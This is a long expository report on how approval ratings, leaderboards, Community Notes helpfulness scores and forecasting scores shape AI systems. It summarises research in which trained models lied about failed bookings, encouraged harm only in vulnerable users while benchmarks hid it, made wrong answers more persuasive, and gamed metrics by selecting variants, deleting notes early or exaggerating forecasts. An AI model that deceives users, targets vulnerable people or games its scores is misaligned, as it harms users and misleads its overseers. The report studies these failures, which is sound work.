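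Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But its release process didn't test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It chose to follow the numbers, and later said this was the wrong decision.

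OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or hallucination even if the A/B results looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. User approval would no longer be enough to justify a release. OpenAI still valued user feedback. It noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem that weekend.

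### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of the problem in a simulation the year before. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that simulated users, played by other language models, had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to report bookings that did not exist. In another setting, which resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

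At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from their background descriptions, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2%. This still happened when the researchers removed the mention of gullibility from those users' descriptions.

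A model gets the highest average approval score by treating the 2% of users who are vulnerable differently from the rest, which pleases both groups. Giving everyone good advice would lose the approval of the 2%. The harm is also hard to find. Someone who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing none with vulnerable users. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

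The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

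The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many real people would. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. Their models are also small and now old, though they saw similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The incentive to treat vulnerable users differently doesn't depend on model size, and a more capable model would presumably be better at recognising those users.

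### Whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training a model with human feedback hardly improved its accuracy, but people approved of its answers more often and accepted more of the wrong ones. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge whether a piece of code worked. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two different rewards, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

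| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

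These results now look much weaker. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code behind them. Carroll had also co-led the study of simulated users, so he already took the general danger seriously. They found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model hadn't seen the passages at all. These faults left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

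Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but perhaps not everything else that went wrong. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. About 30% of the programming problems had also lost some of their text, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

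Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They said cutting text is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents either.

The second point partly applies to user ratings. A person who asks a chatbot about a document they haven't read is much like a reward model that can't see the passage. But a deployed chatbot usually has the document, so it can give a true answer for training to reinforce. The repeat experiment is good evidence that a reward learned from people's preferences can improve accuracy when both the model and the grader can see the facts. It is weaker evidence for questions where the user has nothing to check the answer against.

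### Gaming a public vote by selection

A developer can also benefit from votes without training on them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into scores, which it publishes as a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The site let companies test variants this way and withhold the scores of those they dropped.

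Choosing the highest scorer raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because some score higher by chance. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

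*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the organisers at LMArena, puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because luck matters less as votes accumulate. The organisers rightly objected that the much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation, of up to 100 points, depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. But the ranking still placed one above the other, and a casual reader would have thought it was better.

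LMArena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so that the lucky part of the score disappears. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes are a sensible remedy for luck, but they can't correct for the voters' taste. If one of 27 variants is better at pleasing people, perhaps because it is more cheerful or more confident, it will keep its lead however many people vote. LMArena counts any lasting gain as a real improvement in the model, which is true only if the voters' preferences are the goal.

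The programmer Simon Willison had a different complaint about the organisers' first reply, in which they stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. He said that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives everyone else of useful information about how well those companies build models.

Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of Arena data in the mix. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival on a test made of Arena prompts. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied, fairly, that the test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show that human voters would have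 rewarded the change as much. Still, the model didn't improve on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of Singh's colleagues worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Asking users better questions

Social media companies have dealt with a similar problem for longer, and their experience is more encouraging. A click shows only that something caught a person's attention, so some platforms also ask people afterwards what they thought of it. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers to give videos they have watched one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos that get four or five stars as "valued" watch time, and trains a model to predict how other viewers would have answered.

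Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a workshop with people from industry and universities. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding surveys about individual items can retain more of them. Effects on broader attitudes, such as overall satisfaction, were seldom large enough to detect in experiments.

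So a well-worded survey can be a better target than clicks. But the platforms measured retention and stated satisfaction, and neither shows whether people's beliefs became more accurate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants' considered ratings of quality favoured the flattering chatbot, as did their answers about whether they would return.

Asking users for ratings later would help with some failures. If a chatbot tells a traveller about a booking that doesn't exist, the traveller will probably give it a thumbs-up that day and a very different rating at the airport. Waiting may help less when a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a quarrel, because that person may never discover the mistake. Asking Cheng and colleagues' participants whether the flattering chatbot was honest wouldn't have helped either, because many of them described it as objective, fair or honest.

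## Community Notes: a helpfulness score that AI writers are built to earn

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, also relies on users' approval but counts it differently. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since copied the idea.

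The helpfulness score is a proxy for whether a note leaves readers better informed. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, and a system whose notes score well is allowed to submit more. X also publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code, so anyone can study the results. This makes Community Notes the clearest live test so far of an epistemic metric under optimization pressure.

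### How the score rewards agreement across camps

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that the algorithm breaks each rating into four parts:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous this rater is. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoint. The algorithm infers them from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is on the left or right. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that a rater's factor closely matches their politics in practice. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their factors is positive and the algorithm predicts a higher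 rating.

The note intercept is the appeal that remains after allowing for all this, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to shared politics wherever it can, so a note needs support from both sides to get a high intercept. The basic rule is to publish a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

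Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty are in a camp with a factor of +1 and 20 are in a camp with a factor of −1. Both notes get 80 helpful ratings, so a simple vote would rank them equally. The first note's helpful ratings all come from the larger camp, while the second note's come from 80% of each camp. If we ignore the overall mean, the rater intercepts and the penalties, the share of the larger camp that rates a note helpful is the note's intercept plus its factor, and the share of the smaller camp is its intercept minus its factor.

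| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Overall approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.8 |

In this simplified version, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, so the larger camp carries no extra weight. The real algorithm first subtracts the overall mean and each rater's usual generosity, which makes real intercepts lower, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.4 threshold.

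Unlike a flattering chatbot, which needs to please only its user, a note has to please people with opposing views. If M = G + E, the factors absorb much of the political part of E.

### Pressure from raters

People who want to keep a note off a post can vote it down. Nobody knows how helpful real notes are, so Truong and colleagues simulated the system to find out how many people it would take. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and bias, and each of 10,750 raters a bias and a degree of generosity. They generated about 1.8 million ratings with the same four-part formula plus some noise, matched the mix of ratings to X's data, and ran X's published code on the result.

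Some of the simulated raters were "bad", meaning they rated unhelpful notes honestly but voted down notes that were good enough to publish. When they voted down every such note, the system published only unhelpful notes once bad raters made up about 12% of the total. When they attacked only notes with one political slant, the system suppressed every helpful note with that slant once they reached about 20%, but treated other notes normally. If honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group of as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of its targets.

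The failure is sudden because of how X filters raters. X ignores people whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time, which removes most bad raters while they are rare. Once there are enough bad raters to change the verdicts, their ratings start to match the verdicts and the filter stops removing them.

The simulation favours X by assuming that the scoring model correctly describes how people rate. It also works against X, because its bad raters are numerous and good at recognising helpful notes. X's data for June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% of them would be roughly 138,000 accounts. An attacker could target a few notes with far fewer accounts, but the simulation didn't test this.

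The attacks hardly changed the share of unhelpful notes that got published. Bad raters of this kind mostly suppress helpful notes, and a coordinated attack can be detected because the publication rate for the targeted notes falls from about 20% to 1%. Even with no bad raters, 30 to 40% of helpful notes went unpublished. That share was only 1.3% in a smaller test where every rater rated every note, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the loss.

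Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, identify another weakness. The algorithm treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings, and it relies most on neutral raters, so new accounts are among those it relies on most. It also gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for politics. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings, adjusted for politics, track the combined judgment of everyone else. In tests on 45 million real ratings, their method reached the same accuracy with 26 to 40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved the scores much less.

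Goyal and colleagues say there is no ground truth for a note's quality, so "accuracy" here means closeness to the score a note would get from many more ratings. Their method should help against vandals and careless raters, but it could reduce the influence of the one rater who opens a note's source and finds that it doesn't support the note.

### How X rations AI writers

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, through an interface called the AI Note Writer API. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six belong to the Community Notes team, so they are evaluating a system they run.

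A new AI writer has to pass three automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, a classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will like a note. No check tests whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it.

After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

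hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided)

Each term is a number of notes. A note is undecided if raters haven't reached a verdict on it. The main version of the formula covers the last 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that it doesn't penalize writers for covering obscure posts.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
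| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An AI writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes, and its expected surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful notes rises from 5 a day to 100. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% end up Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4%, the difference between the two, and could submit only five notes a day. X therefore selects strongly for AI writers whose notes raters like, even if their developers never train a model on ratings.

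The formula has a loophole. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which raters would judge 15 Helpful and 10 Not Helpful. Its hit rate is 5%, which allows it 15 notes a day. If it deletes the ten bad notes before raters reach a verdict, they still count in the total but are no longer subtracted from the successes. The hit rate becomes 15%, and the allowance can rise to 200 notes a day. Readers see the same 15 notes either way. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, which is a good reason for X to allow it, but the higher hit rate doesn't mean the writer has become better at writing notes.

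### The Community Writer

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built themselves. Its code is open, and it uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as other AI writers. Nearly every stage uses a model to predict what raters will approve.

The first of these models chooses posts by estimating the chance that each will end up with a Helpful note, based on the post's content, its author's history and how people are reacting to it. It passes only 17% of the posts in the largest feed of candidates.

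Two language models then research the post and draft notes. One is Grok 4.20, which is told in a long prompt to consider whether the post is misleading and whether readers would value a correction. The other, CN Grok, was further trained on what people found helpful in the past. Each model can decline to write or produce up to three drafts. In a small-scale form of best-of-n selection, the system keeps the draft most likely to please raters, according to the same predictor that X uses to admit new writers.

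The draft then goes through several filters. One is another customized Grok model that predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. A second compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third, which has more to do with truth, examines screenshots of the post and of the note's sources. If the note says that a photo is old, for example, this filter checks that the same photo appears in the older source.

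After submission, a deletion model checks a note's incoming ratings every minute. Once the note has at least three ratings, the model can delete it if it seems unlikely to succeed.

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful, while receiving 22% of the ratings. It produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined, partly because early deletion stopped its failed notes from collecting more ratings. Readers may well have benefited, since 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no human-written note, and by September X was showing 86% more Helpful notes a day than before AI writers arrived.

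The hit rate counts only the notes that a writer submits, so skipping a false post on which raters are unlikely to agree doesn't lower it. Shortly before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Human writers missed those posts too, so this doesn't prove that the quota is the cause, but the quota gives AI writers little reason to write the missing notes.

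The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six that dominate. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but X both defines the score and runs the system that does best on it. Any habit that system picks up in training could affect about half the notes that people see.

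### The prediction of helpfulness hacking

Three of the six people who described the Community Writer, including Miller and Baxter, had warned about this kind of optimization in 2025 (Li et al.). They predicted that language models optimized for helpfulness scores might become very good at writing persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that were wrong, which they called "helpfulness hacking". This could happen whenever rated helpfulness and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, and they expected the risk to grow as models became able to assemble impressive evidence for almost any claim.

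They also proposed training on the score, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of people would rate a draft and combine those predictions into an expected note intercept, which the writing model would learn to maximize. Compared with training on ordinary preferences, this rewards a model much less for taking sides. But the reward model may mispredict the ratings, and the raters themselves may misjudge the note.

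Li and colleagues worried that a simple version would converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggested rewarding novelty as well. That might keep notes from all sounding alike, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. Their suggestion to have two AIs debate a note is more relevant to accuracy. One would attack the note, looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, while the other defended it, so that raters could judge an argument instead of investigating from scratch.

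CN Grok was trained on what people found helpful, which is close to what Li and colleagues proposed. The June figures show that a system built to earn Helpful verdicts can earn a lot of them, but not whether it did so by hacking the score. Miller and colleagues measured verdicts, speed and efficiency, and didn't check whether the notes were factually accurate.

They cite an earlier finding that 97% of sampled notes were entirely accurate as evidence that Community Notes is accurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes the study, in which reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The notes came from the year after December 2022, long before X opened the API to AI writers.

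### What outside studies have measured

No independent study published in 2026 appears to measure the accuracy of AI-written notes separately from their rated helpfulness, though several come close enough to be useful.

Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Both work outside X but had co-written the 2025 paper with members of X's team. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

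The reasons raters gave suggest that this advantage came mostly from sourcing and tone. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters credited AI notes with good sources more often (58% against 51% of favourable ratings). In ratings that were not fully favourable, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%), but incorrect about equally often (24% against 23%). AI notes received fewer unfavourable ratings, so "incorrect" tags may have been somewhat rarer among all their ratings.

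AI notes cited outlets that scored higher for factual reporting on an outside scale from 0 to 5, averaging 3.5 compared with 3.2 for human notes. This is mildly encouraging, but a note can still misreport what a reliable outlet said.

A larger study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, covered 31,464 AI notes written up to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes on which raters reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. R Street treats this success rate as a measure of quality, but it depends entirely on raters' verdicts, and deleting notes early can inflate it. If 90 notes would succeed and 40 would fail, deleting 30 of the likely failures raises the success rate from 69% to 90%. R Street's figures don't show how much of the gap between AI and human notes comes from early deletion.

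R Street also found that raters rejected many AI notes that were factually accurate. One note correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed the joke. The most common complaint about AI notes was "Note not needed", in 50.6% of unfavourable ratings. Raters seem right to object to true but pointless notes, so the score isn't always at fault when helpfulness and accuracy differ.

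*Fact-check?* (2026) compares X's notes with Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Among ratings of notes that flagged a post, 54.7% were "helpful" when Grok judged the post false and 47.8% when it judged the post true. X's decisions about which notes to display separated the two groups better. It displayed a note on 27.5% of the false posts that had received one and on 15.5% of the true ones. The system therefore favours notes on false posts, but by less than one would hope. Grok can be wrong, and a note on an accurate post may add something true, so these figures can't give an error rate for notes. They also aren't broken down by who wrote the notes.

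Some direct evidence suggests that raters reward factual corrections. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the helpfulness score rose most when Grok accepted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. We would expect this if raters noticed when a note got its facts right, but the analysis covers only 285 revisions and doesn't check whether the challenges were correct.

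Raters have caught some errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found numerous mistakes in early AI notes, including a claim that President Trump left office for good in 2021. Raters kept that note off the site. They also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway and a senator repeated the claim.

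These studies make it unlikely that AI writers have filled X with obviously wrong notes, but they can't rule out a smaller rise in convincing errors. Outside experts could check for such a rise by reviewing a few hundred displayed AI notes, much as the doctors did with vaccine notes.

### Errors that both camps share

The scoring algorithm uses only the ratings. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters misjudge a note in opposite directions, the factors can account for the disagreement, but if they misjudge it in the same direction, the error raises or lowers the note's intercept just as a real difference in quality would.

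Suppose 80% of each camp in the simplified example rates a false but polished note helpful. Its intercept is 0.8, the same as the honest note's in the table. If a true note embarrasses one party, 95% of one camp and 25% of the other might rate it helpful, giving it an intercept of 0.6. The false note ranks higher, and more ratings from the same kinds of people would make that ranking more certain.

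Both camps are most likely to be wrong together when neither can easily check the facts, as can happen with technical subjects and breaking news. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an AI that at first called a disputed election result anomalous, because the rumour was already online and the corrections weren't. It disputed the rumour only once the corrections had been indexed. A note written in the meantime could cite real posts, sound careful and still be wrong. In that election raters were probably too polarized to approve such a note, but they might well approve one about a subject that doesn't divide them.

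Shared tastes can have the same effect. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) looked for persuasion techniques in notes and found almost no overall link between persuasive language and helpfulness ratings. But notes that oversimplified causes or consequences tended to get higher ratings. People across the political spectrum may prefer a tidy explanation, in which case a bridging score would reward it.

Requiring agreement across camps also keeps partisan appeals from working well, so a model trained on the score has to find something that both sides like. Good sources, a neutral tone and a direct answer are the obvious candidates, and the outside studies suggest that AI writers have improved on all three. The score therefore seems to have worked fairly well as a target so far. But as AI writers become more alike on those qualities, more of the remaining differences in score will come from things raters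 can't check, which writers could exploit through helpfulness hacking.

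## Scores tied to checkable answers and later outcomes

Some scores compare a model's output with an established fact or with what later happens, so an answer gets no credit just for pleasing its reader. This comparison can correct a mistake shared by raters from opposing camps, which more votes won't do. With forecasts, the model also can't have memorized the answer, since a question about next month doesn't have one yet. These scores are the most likely to survive optimization, though a lot depends on which score developers use and who chooses the questions.

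### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is a poor target on its own. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some city. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

Such a forecaster can even beat an honest, better-informed one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that on every previously known calibration measure, a forecaster never does worse by replacing all its forecasts with their average. In one example, the true chances of many events are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Someone who always says 50% has a calibration error close to zero, while someone who reports each event's exact chance has an error of at least a third on the basic measure, which doesn't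 sort forecasts into bands. Because no two honest forecasts are the same, that measure compares each one with a single event that either happened or didn't.

Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that gives honest forecasts the lowest expected error. But with enough data, the error still approaches zero for a forecaster who always says 30% about events that happen 30% of the time, because those forecasts are calibrated.

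Rewarding honesty is even harder when outcomes arrive one at a time. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 coin flips a 50% chance of heads, and 53 land heads. It then has to forecast some events that it knows won't happen. If it says 50% for six of them, its record at 50% becomes 53 out of 106, and its calibration looks perfect. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example and proves that in this setting no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet the basic requirements for measuring calibration.

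A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport, because an honest forecast has the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

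The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if the report is honest. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 1.0 raises the penalty to 0.30, and hedging to 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The six false forecasts that repaired the coin-flipper's record would each have received a penalty of 0.25 instead of zero.

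The Brier score also rewards knowledge. The forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21. A second forecaster who can distinguish the half of days on which it never rains from the half with a 60% chance is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12.

### What remains open to gaming

The guarantee applies to a forecaster who answers questions chosen by someone else, cares only about the expected score, and can't affect the event. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

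Forecasters who choose their own questions can lower their average Brier score by choosing easy ones. An honest forecast of a 95% event has an expected score of 0.0475, less than a quarter of the expected score for a 70% event. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasters who want a low average, and whose current average is p(1 − p), should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, they should skip everything between 20% and 80%, though these may be the questions on which other people most want advice.

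Some platforms instead compare each forecast with the crowd's. If they add up these relative scores, forecasters have a reason to answer more questions, but they can do so by copying the crowd. Suppose two people give an event chances of 40% and 80%. A newcomer who knows nothing about the event and reports the average, 60%, beats their mean score by 0.04 whether or not it happens.

For an AI benchmark, the simplest remedy is to fix the list of questions and penalize missing answers. This is harder for a score based on real conversations, because users choose the questions and the tool partly determines which ones it answers plainly.

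A model can also answer every question while giving almost no information. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to name one answer and state its confidence, q. Under the Brier reward, it earned 1 − (1 − q)² if it was right and −q² if it was wrong.

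*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced an equivalent reward, considers whether a model might choose answers that are certain to be wrong, since it can be perfectly calibrated about those. In theory it has no incentive to, because a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, while a guess with a chance q of being right, stated with confidence q, scores q² on average. But on hard questions the difference is tiny. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, and Chandak and colleagues' model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

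Adding a point for a correct answer fixed this by raising the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by stating it honestly. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved while the Brier score didn't get worse. A model rewarded for accuracy alone became so overconfident that it scored worse than one that always reported zero confidence.

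Prizes for first place encourage exaggeration. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, she would win if the event happens, raising her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

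Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, used this kind of strategy. He modelled the games, modelled what his rivals would submit, and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that chooses its winner without randomness cannot always make honesty the best strategy. One of their solutions is to hold a lottery for each event, with better odds for better forecasts, and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of events grows. But AI leaderboards normally rank models by score, and a developer who cares only about first place has the same reason to exaggerate.

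A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, and quotes an explicit statement of that assumption from 1956. The assumption might not hold for a chatbot that millions of people consult.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% becomes the true chance of a run. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. The AI gets the best (lowest)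 expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, even though the true chance is then about 95%.

Some scoring rules can partly correct for forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the incentive to manipulate events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no question, a scoring rule can make the best report as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one, but that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. These results are theoretical, and for most questions a single tool's forecast presumably changes very little.

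### Training models on outcomes

Despite these loopholes, training models on proper scores has mostly improved their forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on synthetic questions and resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier score as the reward. They tested it on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates came after all the training questions had resolved. When seven forecasts were averaged per question, its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model without this training, and its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Market prices were still better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

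The forecasting company Mantic got a similar result with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model scored slightly higher than much stronger general models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Its forecasts also differed enough from the others' to get the largest weight, 40%, in the best combination of models.

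Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model both to search the news and to forecast. After training, the outcome it rated most likely was right on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (With several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them and can be as high as 2.) To find the source of the gain, the researchers had several other models forecast using only the articles that the trained or untrained model had found. The trained model's articles improved the score of every one of these other models, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities, but the model had also learned to find more useful evidence.

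Better calibration doesn't always make a model's forecasts informative. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) cut a model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But a forecaster who always says 50% would score 0.25, which is better than both. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was nearly certain. Even so, market prices scored 0.189.

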